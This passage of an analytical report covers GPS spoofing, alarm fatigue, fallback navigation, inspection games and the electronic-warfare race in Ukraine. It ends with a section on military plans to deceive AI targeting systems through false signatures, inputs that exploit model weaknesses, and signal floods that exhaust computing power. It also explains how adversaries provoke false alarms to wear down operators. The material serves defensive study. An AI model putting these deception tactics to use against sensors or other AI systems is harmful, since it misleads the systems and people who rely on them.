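A designer who lowers the threshold to avoid misses may therefore lose some of the benefit, because operators respond less often to the extra alarms. Yamani considers the experiment's error rate of about 30% unrealistically high. But as the base-rate example shows, a detector with a much lower error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, so even an accurate detector can cause alarm fatigue.

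Other studies suggest that people rarely abandon an unreliable alarm completely. In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, pilots used a simulated missile-warning sensor. As its false alarm rate rose, they trusted it less, reacted more slowly and preferred less automation. They still chose some automation over none, perhaps because of the danger of the task.

People may depend too much on an alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites evidence that they can keep depending on an automated aid when its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better by ignoring it.

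### False warnings in airliners

GPS spoofing has repeatedly set off false alarms for airline pilots. A ground proximity warning system uses the aircraft's position to determine whether terrain lies ahead, so a false position can trigger a "pull up" warning when the aircraft is flying safely at high altitude.

In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt cites an estimate that GPS interference affects around 900 flights a day. Some pilots switch off the terrain alarms, and the president of an international pilots' federation told her that the false warnings were "becoming normalized". OPSGROUP, an association for people who work in flight operations, reported in 2024 that false alerts had become routine, sometimes occurring hours after the spoofing, and that many crews were inhibiting the terrain warning system.

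The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that some pilots had pulled up unnecessarily. Airlines were also telling crews that they might sometimes have to ignore the command to pull up. A workgroup summary published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, called the number of false alerts "astounding" and warned that crews were coming to accept the risk as normal.

The US Federal Aviation Administration shares this concern. Its list of possible effects on pilots, reproduced in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, includes mistrust of cockpit systems and late or inaccurate responses to alerts.

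These reports show crews disabling a system that had greatly reduced crashes into terrain, a more serious response than the slower reactions in the missile-warning experiment. They don't measure how often pilots have ignored a true terrain warning.

### Provoking alarms on purpose

The false terrain warnings are mostly a side effect of military transmitters that usually target drones and missiles. An adversary can also provoke alarms deliberately, to exhaust the people who respond to them or to make a platform abort its mission.

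In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) study the first tactic in industrial control rooms and call it informational denial of service. In their example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with the wrong password while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login attempts trigger so many alerts that the operators don't respond in time to the one about the reactor.

The effect depends on how many alarms people can check. Suppose an operator can investigate ten alarms an hour, and the detector raises 37 in that hour, only one of them real. If they all look alike, the operator has a 27% chance of checking the real one. If the adversary provokes another 54 false alarms, the chance falls to 11%.

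Huang and Zhu propose making some categories of alert less noticeable, so that operators can finish investigating the others. Their software uses the results of earlier inspections to learn which categories to play down. In simulations, it reduced the risk from these attacks by as much as 20%. The most destructive campaigns in their model also took more resources than an attacker could sustain. But the simulations don't show how well the method would work for people supervising drones.

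An adversary can make a platform abandon its mission by sending a false signal that is easy to detect. If a drone returns home after every alarm, the adversary doesn't have to mislead its navigation. A more accurate detector doesn't solve this, because the signal is false and the alarm is correct. The best remedy is a response that disrupts the mission less, such as ignoring GPS for a short time, so that the adversary gains less by provoking alarms.

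An adversary may also provoke alarms until the defender raises the threshold, then begin the real attack. In the earlier example with a shift of two standard deviations, raising the threshold from two to three would cut the detection rate from about 50% to 16%. Before raising a threshold, a defender should check whether the unwanted alarms come from ordinary causes, such as reflections, or from someone who would benefit from a higher threshold.

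### Sequential tests

A sequential test collects evidence until it has enough to decide, instead of deciding after a fixed number of windows. It multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive windows and compares the product with two limits. It raises an alarm if the product is above the upper limit, accepts the signal if the product is below the lower limit, and otherwise waits for the next window.

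For the detector with 87% detection and 1% false alarms, each alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 87. Each quiet window multiplies them by 0.13 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.13. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, and assuming independent errors, the results are:

| Sequence | Chance of deception |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 8% |
| Alarm, quiet, alarm | 50% |
| Two alarms in a row | 88% |

If a false alarm is 0.4 times as harmful as a miss, acting makes sense once the chance of deception exceeds 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%. Two alarms are therefore enough, even with a quiet window between them, and waiting for three in a row takes too long. CUSUM, the running total used on residuals, applies a similar idea to an attack that may begin at any time. All these tests need adjusting when false alarms cluster, because the second alarm then adds less evidence than the first.

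### Thresholds for different places and phases of flight

A threshold can also change with the base rate of deception. *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* suggests assuming a higher probability of spoofing when a receiver enters an area where spoofers have been active. If one window in 20 is deceptive there, an alarm has an 82% chance of being real, compared with 8% for the same detector where the base rate is one in 1,000.

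Airlines have some of the data they would need to estimate a base rate for spoofing. The *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Hotspots include the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the Baltic. These counts can't serve directly as the base rate, because they record lost signals and include jamming. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

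Deceivers also choose where and how often to attack, so a higher threshold in quiet areas gives them a reason to strike there.

The danger of missing a terrain warning changes during a flight. Crew guidance from the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) recommends switching off the terrain system's look-ahead warnings at cruise altitude, if the airline has an approved procedure. Missing a warning there carries almost no risk because the aircraft is high above any mountain, but missing one during descent could be fatal.

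The system may still be unreliable when the crew needs it again. IATA says a GPS receiver can often take more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. According to ICAO's summary, the terrain system may not work properly after spoofing even if GPS coverage returns.

### Graded alarms

A platform can also use a lower threshold for responses that incur a small loss and a higher one for those that incur a large loss. Suppose deception affects one window in a thousand, and comparing GPS with another sensor incurs 1% of the loss from a miss. If the comparison would reveal the deception, the rule requires a likelihood ratio of about 10. Switching off GPS, which incurs 40% of the loss from a miss, requires a ratio of about 400.

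One alarm from the example detector has a ratio of 87, which justifies the comparison but not switching off GPS. Two independent alarms have a combined ratio of 87 × 87, or about 7,600, which justifies switching off GPS as well.

A graded system can show how certain a warning is, so a mild warning that turns out to be wrong may seem less like a failure. But frequent mild warnings still take up attention. Where a platform can make the comparison automatically, it can log weak evidence and alert the operator only if the comparison also suggests deception.

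## What a platform should do after an alarm

After an alarm, a platform has reason to doubt a sensor, but it still has to steer or stay in the air. It can respond mildly or drastically, and drastic responses usually do more harm if the alarm was false:

| Response | Benefit if the signal is deceptive | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Give the sensor less weight | Slows the effect of the false signal | Slightly less accurate position |
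| Exclude the sensor | Stops the effect | Position errors start to build up |
| Navigate by other means | Limits those errors | Extra computing, and poor accuracy in some places |
| Slow down or hold position | Gives time to check | Delay and battery use, or a car in the way of traffic |
| Land or stop | Ends the journey in the wrong direction | A lost mission, perhaps a damaged vehicle |
| Hand over to a human | Adds knowledge the platform lacks | An interruption, and a slower response next time |

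The mildest response is to give the suspect sensor less weight. In the earlier example, the Kalman filter moved its estimate 36% of the way towards each GPS report. If it treats GPS as three times less accurate, it moves only 6% of the way, so a report that is 6 m off shifts the estimate by 0.35 m instead of 2.2 m. If the alarm was false, the typical position error after a correction rises only from about 1.0 m to 1.1 m. But this response only slows the drift towards a false position. If that position stays where it is, the estimate moves halfway to it in about 11 readings.

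Sharma (2026), in *NGPS*, compared weighting with exclusion on a drone that finds its position by matching camera images to satellite pictures. The typical error was 3.29 m when the filter treated all matches alike, 3.11 m when it excluded doubtful ones and 2.94 m when it weighted each match by its quality. Exclusion also produced the largest single error, 8.14 m, compared with 6.87 m for weighting. These mismatches were accidental, however, and a spoofer can make a false signal look high-quality, so exclusion is safer once deception is likely.

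### How long inertial navigation lasts

A platform that excludes GPS can navigate by its inertial sensors, but its position error grows with the square of time. In the earlier example, an accelerometer error of about one thousandth of gravity put the position off by 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten.

A drone that misjudges its tilt by 0.06 degrees makes an error of the same size, because it mistakes a small part of gravity for sideways acceleration. The designer can turn the earlier formula round to find how long the platform stays within a safe margin:

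time = √(2 × margin ÷ accelerometer error)

With a 50 m margin, this gives about 100 seconds. An accelerometer ten times as good extends it only to a little over five minutes.

Slowing down can therefore make a drone's position estimate less accurate. A drone flying 2 km on inertial sensors at 20 m/s takes 100 seconds, and its estimate ends up 49 m off. At half the speed, it takes 200 seconds and the estimate ends up 196 m off. A car that uses wheel sensors doesn't have this problem, because the error from those sensors depends mainly on the distance travelled.

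Hovering can also be unsafe, because a drone has to measure its own movement to stay in place. Psiaki and Humphreys note that GPS spoofing has sent a hovering drone into an unplanned dive. A drone that hovers after an alarm should hold its position using a camera or another sensor that doesn't depend on GPS.

### Matching the ground to maps and images

Zeng and colleagues regard GNSS as the only practical source of precise positions over long periods, and inertial and visual navigation as short-term substitutes. Recent flights suggest this view is too pessimistic for drones over well-mapped land.

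Sharma flew a drone five times, for 6 to 12 minutes each, at heights of 60 to 150 m. The typical position error was 10.37 m with only a camera and inertial sensors. Matching the camera's view to satellite pictures once or twice a second reduced it to 2.94 m. With matching, the error was lowest (about 2 m) at heights of 80 to 100 m and highest (6 m) at 150 m. The method found no usable match 13% of the time, and the drone must fly at least about 40 m up for its view to resemble a satellite picture.

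It may also fail after spoofing. To save computation, the software searches a square only about 90 m across, centred on the drone's expected position. If a spoofer has already shifted that estimate by 200 m, the correct picture may lie outside the square.

A method that searches a much larger area can recover a lost position. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes software that finds buildings in the camera images, draws triangles between neighbouring ones, and looks for triangles of the same shape and size in a public database of building outlines. Many triangles closely resemble others elsewhere in a city, so each match counts only as a vote for a location, and the true location gets the most votes.

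The software located the drone on all seven flights when it searched an area of 254 km², with errors of 4 to 38 m. When it searched 452 km², it succeeded on five. The method needs buildings, so it won't work over forest or sea. It also uses the drone's height to convert pixels to metres, so the height must come from a barometer or another source that a GPS spoofer can't change.

Close to the ground, roofs and trees look too different from satellite pictures for a drone to match them. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone built for a competition that required flying below 25 m on a 9 km course without GNSS. The drone used lidar to map the edges of tall objects, such as buildings and trees, and matched them to public height data. Its team won, and was the only one to fly for kilometres with much less drift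 than the drone's motion sensors alone would have produced.

None of these flights involved spoofing, so they show how well a drone can navigate without GPS, but not how well it can do so when spoofing has already corrupted its starting position.

### Other radio signals

A platform can also find its position from ground-based radio signals. Mobile phone masts are common in cities, but the positions they give are often wrong by tens or hundreds of metres. eLoran, a system of powerful long-wave transmitters, covers large areas and is much harder to jam than GPS. Its designers aimed for an accuracy of 8 to 20 m near harbours that broadcast local corrections.

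An adversary can also target a radio fallback. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) warns that the programmable radios used for GPS spoofing also threaten related services, including the satellites that broadcast corrections to GPS. A second radio system therefore adds less protection than it appears to if one adversary can imitate both. The adversary would need a different kind of attack to deceive a camera or lidar.

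### Recovering the true satellite signals

If the spoofer has imitated every satellite, excluding the false signals leaves the receiver with none to calculate its position from. Elmiger, Marti and Studer (2025), in *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing*, point out that Galileo's message authentication can reveal an attack but, by itself, can't restore the position either. To restore it, the receiver has to find the true signals underneath the false ones.

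After an alarm, a receiver can remove the false signal by estimating its delay, strength and phase, generating a copy and subtracting that copy from the incoming signal. *SemperFi* (2021) did this with a single antenna on hardware small enough for a drone. In most attack scenarios, it recovered the position to within 20 m, and it took less than 10 seconds.

In *Leveraging Advanced ML to Detect and Mitigate Spoofing and Jamming*, Syam, Khan and colleagues built a device that cleans the signal before it reaches an ordinary receiver. On a TEXBAT recording with a stationary receiver, it reduced the position error by up to 70%. Even with that reduction, a 600 m error would still be 180 m. The device needs strong satellite signals and a receiver that was tracking the true ones before the attack. It also assumes that the stronger of two copies of a signal is the false one, so an attacker who kept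 the false signal weaker might cause the device to remove the true one.

The British company FocalPoint uses the vehicle's movement instead. Its software adds up each satellite's signal over one to five seconds while correcting for the vehicle's motion towards that satellite. This strengthens the true signal and mostly cancels out signals from other directions. In September 2025, FocalPoint recorded a replay attack at Jammertest in which the false signal arrived about 14 microseconds late and hid the true one. The software made the true signal visible again, but FocalPoint ran the test itself and did not report the position error.

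When the test vehicle was stationary, the software could still track the true signal but no longer weakened the replayed one. A car that stops after an alarm would therefore lose part of this protection.

### Returning to the last trusted state

A platform that switches to inertial navigation at the moment of the alarm starts from a position and velocity that the spoofer may already have corrupted. It can avoid this by going back:

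1. During normal operation, it regularly saves its position, velocity, orientation and sensor corrections, and keeps a record of recent sensor readings.
2. After an alarm, it estimates when the deception began and loads the last state it saved before then.
3. It replays the recorded readings from the sensors it still trusts, up to the present.
4. It continues without the suspect sensor.

Suppose a false signal moves the estimated position away at 2 metres per second for 20 seconds before the alarm, and the filter accepts both the position and the velocity. The estimate is then 40 m wrong. Over the next minute, the false velocity adds 120 m and the accelerometer error from the earlier example can add another 18 m, bringing the total to about 180 m. If the platform instead goes back 20 seconds and replays its inertial readings, it will have relied on them for 80 seconds by the end of that minute,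 with an error of about 31 m.

Going back too far also causes error. If the last saved state is five minutes older than the alarm, the error reaches about 635 m. The platform needs the most recent state that the deception hasn't affected, and finding it requires a good estimate of when the attack began. A CUSUM detector provides a rough estimate, because its running total starts to climb from zero at about that time.

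If the inertial sensors are also under attack, the platform can predict its movement from the commands it has sent to its motors. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) describes this as the most straightforward method, but the method assumes an accurate model and very little noise. A drone's model, for example, may account for propeller speed but not for wind.

A platform should try to find out which sensors are affected instead of abandoning them all. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) proposes making this diagnosis before recovery, so that the vehicle can keep using its healthy sensors.

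A complex vehicle also has to save consistent states. If the planner goes back 20 seconds and the controller goes back 10, they will use different positions for the vehicle. In *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues (2022) coordinated the saved states across several levels of software. On a simulated ground robot, this worked better than a Kalman filter without saved states.

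### When to trust a sensor again

A receiver's assessment is poor evidence that an attack has ended. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) analyses a spoofing attack on a receiver's clock at Jammertest 2024. The receiver never reported an uncertainty above 51 nanoseconds, although the disagreement between satellites peaked at around a millisecond, thousands of times larger. *Experimental Evaluation of GNSS Receiver Vulnerability to Spoofing and Jamming* tested five receivers in the laboratory and found that a continuous position fix is not a reliable sign that the position is right.

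A lack of alarms can also be misleading. If a detector looks for distortion during a takeover, it will go quiet once the takeover has succeeded. Suppose the chance of deception is 99% after several alarms, and the earlier detector, which catches 87% of deceptive windows, then stays quiet for five windows in a row. Assuming that each deceptive window has a separate chance of triggering an alarm would lower the estimate to 0.4%, even if the detector was quiet because the takeover had succeeded.

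The platform needs evidence independent of the suspect sensor, but its fallback may be too inaccurate to provide it. After ten minutes of inertial navigation, the position estimate may have drifted enough that a GPS position 1 km away could be genuine, so a spoofer could choose from many believable false positions. Matching the ground below to a map with 20 m accuracy rules out most of them.

Before steering by GPS again, a cautious platform would compare it with its other sensors. If they agree over several minutes and several turns, the platform could give GPS a low weight and raise it gradually. Restoring GPS should require more evidence than rejecting it, or the platform may switch back and forth. The wait depends partly on the equipment. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that a cheap receiver returned to normal quickly after spoofing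 at Jammertest, whereas IATA warns that aircraft receivers often need more than half an hour.

### When the fallback is the target

An adversary who knows how a platform responds to trouble can trigger that response deliberately. Phones near the Kremlin have at times shown their location as Vnukovo airport, nearly 30 km away. A common explanation is that the false signals are meant to stop drones, because many consumer drones land or will not take off when GPS places them near an airport.

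Returning home is another common fallback, but it is a poor response to GPS spoofing if the platform relies on GPS to get there. In 2011, an Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had captured a US RQ-170 surveillance drone by cutting its control link and then giving it a false GPS position, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. US officials blamed a malfunction, and Iran has never proved its account.

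Designers can look for a fallback that is acceptable whether or not the signal is deceptive. This invented example scores the losses for a delivery drone after a GPS alarm:

| Response | Loss if GPS is genuine | Loss if GPS is false |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with GPS | 0 | 100 |
| Return home with GPS | 20 | 100 |
| Land immediately | 30 | 60 |
| Fly to a known safe site by matching the ground | 10 | 15 |

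Landing immediately is risky because the adversary may be waiting below. Flying to a safe site has the smallest worst-case loss, and on average it is better than continuing when the chance of deception is above about 10.5%. If the drone can choose among several safe sites, the adversary also has more trouble predicting where it will land.

After a GPS alarm, a driverless car might slow gently, follow the lane markings by camera and pull over at the next safe place. This doesn't rely on GPS, and it delays the trip by a few minutes if the signal turns out to be genuine. Braking hard in the lane could cause a collision whether or not the signal is genuine.

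### Warning a human in time

A person can help only if the warning leaves enough time:

time left for the person = time until harm − time to detect the deception

If a drone drifts at 2 metres per second in a corridor with 50 m to spare, harm is 25 seconds away. A detector that takes 10 seconds leaves the operator 15 seconds to notice the warning, understand it and act. If that isn't enough, the drone has to switch to a safe fallback before requesting the operator's decision.

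Pilots usually have more time, but they can find spoofing hard to recognise. Lars Amdal, an air ambulance pilot, says in ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* that the displayed position moves and "we cannot know if it is really us moving or the signal".

The European Space Agency (ESA) is supporting a device called JASPER that should show pilots whether a signal is being jammed or spoofed. The German manufacturer f.u.n.k.e. AVIONICS leads the project, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) supplies a receiver that it has already tested in flight. According to ESA's *Jamming/Spoofing Event Recognition System (JASPER)*, the first phase began in September 2025 and targets the Airbus A320. The partners are consulting Lufthansa, Eurowings and Condor so that the product suits real airliners.

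JASPER is loose equipment, so airlines can add it without replacing the aircraft's GNSS receivers. *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that the partners presented the first-phase results on 22 October 2026. Warnings will appear on the electronic flight bag, the device pilots use to read charts and documents. DLR has developed a similar tablet app, CoSAA, which uses a small extra receiver and shows in real time how trustworthy the signals are.

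This design avoids rebuilding the cockpit, but it leaves the crew to handle the main problem, because JASPER doesn't remove the interference and the terrain warning system still receives the false position. Pilots who already know about the spoofing can better judge a sudden "pull up" command, but a false JASPER warning could lead them to doubt a genuine command.

### Finding the transmitter

Locating a spoofer rarely saves the platform under attack, but it lets authorities switch off the transmitter and warn others to avoid the area. A receiver with several antennas can measure the signal's direction, and lines drawn along that direction from two different places cross at the transmitter. With an error of 3 degrees, a line is about 500 m off at a distance of 10 km. The platform must also know where it was when it took each measurement, so it first needs a good position estimate from a fallback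 source.

The false clock error can also help locate the transmitter. If all the false signals come from one transmitter, their travel time to the receiver shifts the receiver's clock. When the platform moves 300 m closer to the transmitter, the shift changes by a microsecond. *GNSS Spoofer Localization with Counterfeit Clock Bias Observables in a Dynamic Scenario* uses these changes along the platform's route to estimate the transmitter's position.

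Satellites can search much larger areas. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) presents a way to locate a spoofer during a single pass of one satellite. The researchers tested it with the satellite company Spire Global, using spoofing signals sent from a ground station.

### Hiding that the deception was noticed

Most responses show the deceiver that the deception has failed. The defender can instead pretend to believe it and exploit the deceiver's confidence.

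Britain did this in the Second World War. Germany sent spies to Britain under false identities, and the security service MI5 caught them and persuaded some to keep reporting by radio under British control. Germany continued to trust these agents. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that oversaw them, published a history of the operation in 1972.

In 1944, Germany asked its agents where and when its V-1 flying bombs were landing. Many of the bombs were falling short of central London. R. V. Jones suggested that the agents report the real locations of bombs that had flown too far, paired with the times of bombs that had fallen short. The Germans would then think the short bombs had gone too far, and would reduce the range further.

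Some V-1s carried radio transmitters, which correctly showed that the bombs were falling short. The German commander, Max Wachtel, noticed that this contradicted the agents' reports. He trusted the agents and concluded that the transmitters were faulty.

The plan depended on years of building the agents' credibility and on keeping other sources from exposing the lie. It also required deciding whom to put at risk. Bombs that missed central London could kill people in the south-eastern suburbs, and some ministers objected for that reason. These are decisions for commanders and governments, who can weigh a loss today against an advantage months later.

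A single drone has seconds to decide and usually can't tell who is deceiving it or what they believe. It also can't easily pretend to be fooled. If it follows the false signal, it goes where the adversary wants, and if it doesn't, anyone tracking it can see that the deception has failed. It could broadcast the false position while flying the correct route, but nearby aircraft might rely on that broadcast to avoid a collision. It is less risky for the drone to record the attack and report it over a secure link, so that its commanders can decide whether to reveal what they know.

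## How deception and detection drive each other's development

When a trick stops working, a deceiver will usually try another, and the defender then needs a new check. Mathematicians study such contests as inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to look. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the early work to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor arms control agreements.

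### A game of checking and deceiving

Suppose a defender pays 1 unit to check a signal, loses 50 if a deception succeeds, and catches 80% of the deceptions it checks. If p is the chance that a signal is deceptive, checking is worth the cost when:

p > 1 ÷ (0.8 × 50) = 2.5%

The deceiver gains 10 from a successful deception and loses 30 when caught. If the defender checks a share q of signals, the deceiver's average gain is:

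10 × (1 − 0.8q) − 30 × 0.8q = 10 − 32q

This falls to zero when the defender checks 31.25% of signals, so checking slightly more than that makes deception unprofitable.

Neither player can settle on a fixed choice. If the defender checks every signal, the deceiver stops deceiving and the checks are wasted. If the defender then stops checking, the deceiver starts again. The game has one equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In this equilibrium both players choose at random, with the deceiver deceiving 2.5% of the time and the defender checking 31.25% of signals.

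In equilibrium, a heavier penalty for deception reduces checking but not deception, an odd result that Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit to Tsebelis. If the penalty doubles to 60, the defender needs to check only 18% of signals, but the deception rate stays at 2.5% because it depends on the defender's payoffs. The rate falls to 0.25% if each check reduces the defender's payoff by only 0.1 units.

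The defender can do better by publicly committing to a rate of checking. In equilibrium, the defender loses an average of 1.25 units per signal, counting both checks and successful deceptions. A defender who commits to checking 32% of signals loses 0.32 units per signal, and the deceiver has no reason to deceive. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. In the model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a player who faces such a commitment obeys the rules as long as the inspector has inspections left.

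Checks can deter deception even if deceivers don't calculate any of this. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also model a population in which players copy whoever seems to be doing better. If the rate of checks stays above 31%, honest players earn more than deceivers, so deception should become less common.

### Cheap, expendable deceivers

Deterrence depends heavily on what the deceiver loses when caught. With the other numbers unchanged, the defender needs to check at least this share of signals:

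| Deceiver's loss when caught | Share of signals to check |
|---|---|
| 60 | 18% |
| 30 | 31% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 2.5 | 100% |
| 1 | no share is enough |

In the bottom row, the deceiver still gains 1.2 units on average when the defender checks everything, because one deception in five succeeds and the penalty for failure is small.

A fishing captain who spoofs the boat's tracker could lose a licence, so random inspections may deter this. A Gerbera decoy drone is cheap and uncrewed, and its owner expects to lose it, so detection adds almost no penalty. The same is true of an unattended transmitter that nobody can trace.

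Against such a deceiver, the defender has to make deception less effective. In the example, the defender could catch more than 91% of deceptions or cut the deceiver's gain from each success to less than 4 units. Cutting the gain may be easier. A drone with a good fallback loses less when a false signal gets through, and an air defence with cheap interceptors wastes less on each decoy.

### A signalling game with an imperfect detector

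The simple inspection game leaves out false alarms. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, include them in a game with two players and a detector:

- The sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't, and sends a true or false message about it at no cost.
- The detector raises an alarm for most false messages and for some true ones.
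- The receiver considers the message and any alarm, then acts.

The receiver wants to act on the truth, and the sender wants to mislead it. In Pawlick and colleagues' main example, the sender owns a computer network of real machines and honeypots, which are fake machines meant to attract intruders. The receiver is an intruder deciding which machines to attack. The same structure fits an army with real missile batteries and wooden copies. The researchers also mention a GPS receiver that checks for spoofing.

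In one game-theoretic model, the receiver of a possibly deceptive signal should sometimes ignore its detector. The receiver in the model's example is an intruder whose honeypot detector has a 90% detection rate and a 30% false alarm rate. The intruder does best by attacking every machine as long as fewer than 19% are honeypots, because most machines are real and an alarm isn't strong enough evidence to justify holding back. Between 19% and 67%, the intruder takes the alarms into account, and both the intruder and the defender choose partly at random.

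The balance between the detector's two kinds of error affects how often the sender tells the truth. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the receiver, and neither fact is so common that the receiver ignores the detector. If the detector has 90% detection and 30% false alarms, the sender tells the truth 75% of the time. With 70% detection and 10% false alarms, the sender tells the truth only 25% of the time. The receiver does equally well in both cases, because it can allow for most messages being false if it knows they are. In numerical tests, the receiver did best when the detector missed deceptions as often as it raised false alarms.

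Deceivers sometimes benefit when their opponent has an accurate detector. Suppose an army has 90 real batteries and 10 realistic copies, and the attacker loses as much by sparing a real battery as by firing at a copy. An attacker with a poor detector ignores it and fires at all 100. An attacker whose detector flags 95% of copies and 5% of real batteries holds fire on everything flagged. On average, this spares 9.5 copies but also 4.5 real batteries. The army is better off than against the poor detector if saving a real battery is worth more than about twice as much as drawing fire onto a copy.

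Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders who use deception shouldn't always try to remove every clue to it, because a clue can deter an attack. The finding comes from numerical examples with only two possible facts and two messages. It also depends on the deceiver having something real to protect, so a GPS spoofer has less reason to welcome a better detector.

### Ukraine's Lima system and Russia's antennas

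The war in Ukraine provides a detailed example of the race, though most of the claims come from Ukrainian officials and soldiers. Ukraine's Lima is a network of transmitters on masts that can jam or spoof satellite navigation. It is used for electronic warfare (EW), the contest to use radio signals and deny them to an enemy. NV's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on Night Watch, the Ukrainian unit that uses Lima.

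The unit's officers say that in November 2025 Lima spoofed a Kinzhal, a hypersonic missile launched from an aircraft, and that the false coordinates caused a course correction so violent that the missile broke up. The unit also says that in 2026 two ballistic missiles aimed at a government site in Kyiv fell into the Dnipro River. NV calls this jamming but also describes Lima filling the area with false coordinates, which is spoofing. Phones across Kyiv showed their location as Peru, which supports the claim that Lima was broadcasting false positions but doesn't prove that those positions made the missiles miss.

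Ukrainian commanders also told the newspaper that Lima suppresses 70% to 95% of radio-guided drones in its area. This range doesn't measure Lima's success against missiles.

Russia responded with antennas that resist jamming. An antenna array can help detect spoofing, and it can also combine the signals its elements receive so that those from chosen directions mostly cancel out while satellite signals still get through. As a rough rule, each extra element lets the antenna suppress one more transmitter.

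*Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported on 12 September that 20-element antennas were due that month. *Ворог почав ставити на "Шахеди" антени з удвічі більшою кількістю елементів* (Костенко, 2026) reports that on 9 October Serhii Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Shahed drones attacking Kyiv had antennas with 32 elements instead of 16. He also thought Russia could add elements much more easily than Ukraine could add jammers. On 2 November, *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) cited an estimate from intelligence officials and experts that Ukraine needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone.

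Doubling the number of jammers doesn't necessarily cost Ukraine more than the antennas cost Russia, because a jammer can work against many drones while each antenna is lost with its drone. Suppose, using invented prices, that a larger antenna adds $1,000 to a drone and a jammer costs $10,000. Fitting the antenna to the 3,065 strike drones that Russia launched in December 2025 would have cost about $3.1 million. Adding 16 jammers in each of 100 places would cost Ukraine $16 million once, or about as much as Russia would spend on antennas in five months at that rate. The example suggests that Ukraine's main difficulty may be building and placing the jammers quickly enough.

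Night Watch and Lima's manufacturer examine the wreckage of Russian weapons to find out what has changed. NV reports that this work led to Lima Quant, an upgrade designed to defeat the new antennas, but gives no success rate for it.

Russia has also started to avoid the contest over satellite signals. On 11 October, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported Beskrestnov's warning that Russian drones can navigate using stored images of the terrain. Geran is the Russian name for the Shahed drone.

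On 2 December 2026, the day a drone attack on Kyiv killed at least nine people, Beskrestnov said that Ukraine had protected the city with two electronic warfare "domes", one against satellite guidance and one against radio control, but that autonomously guided drones were still hitting it. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes him as saying that these drones strike "practically 'at random'". If he is right, the domes have made the attacks less accurate but have not stopped them.

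In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer describes a similar race. He says that some drones turn back when they lose their signal. His unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. The unit has also used spoofing, pretending to be the operator and sending a false command that made drones disconnect and fall, which worked "for a time". After the unit set up its equipment, Russian drones began to fly around it. Jammed or spoofed drones sometimes come down in another country.

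The evidence for these steps is uneven. Wreckage can confirm an antenna's size, but showing why a missile missed is much harder. Several of the claims also come from Beskrestnov, who, according to an NV headline, has accused the Ukrainian general Syrskyi of neglecting electronic warfare. He therefore has a reason to stress the problem's urgency, although Livingstone's report also cites other officials and experts.

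*Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) models players who try to observe each other's preparations, and finds that they lean towards actions whose preparations are harder to observe. Similarly, as Ukraine got better at disrupting satellite signals, Russia had more reason to use navigation that doesn't need them.

### Planning to deceive military AI

Armed forces are also preparing to deceive the software that interprets sensor data. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* reports that Chinese military writers divide an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power. False heat or radar signatures corrupt the data, inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses mislead the algorithms, and a flood of signals uses up the computing power.

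In one Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert, the Red force set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real troops. The Blue force, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys and gave away its own positions. By the time controllers stopped the exercise, Red had "destroyed" more than half of Blue's fire units. This explanation comes from the Red commander, and one exercise is weak evidence of what would happen in a war. But it shows that a decoy can do more than waste ammunition. Red learned from each shot what Blue believed and where Blue was, much as US codebreakers learned what "AF" meant from the false report of a water shortage at Midway.

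Chinese forces are also preparing for enemies' attempts to deceive them. A drone regiment added real and fake targets to its training in August 2023, and military writers want commanders to practise overruling their own AI in war games that include deception.

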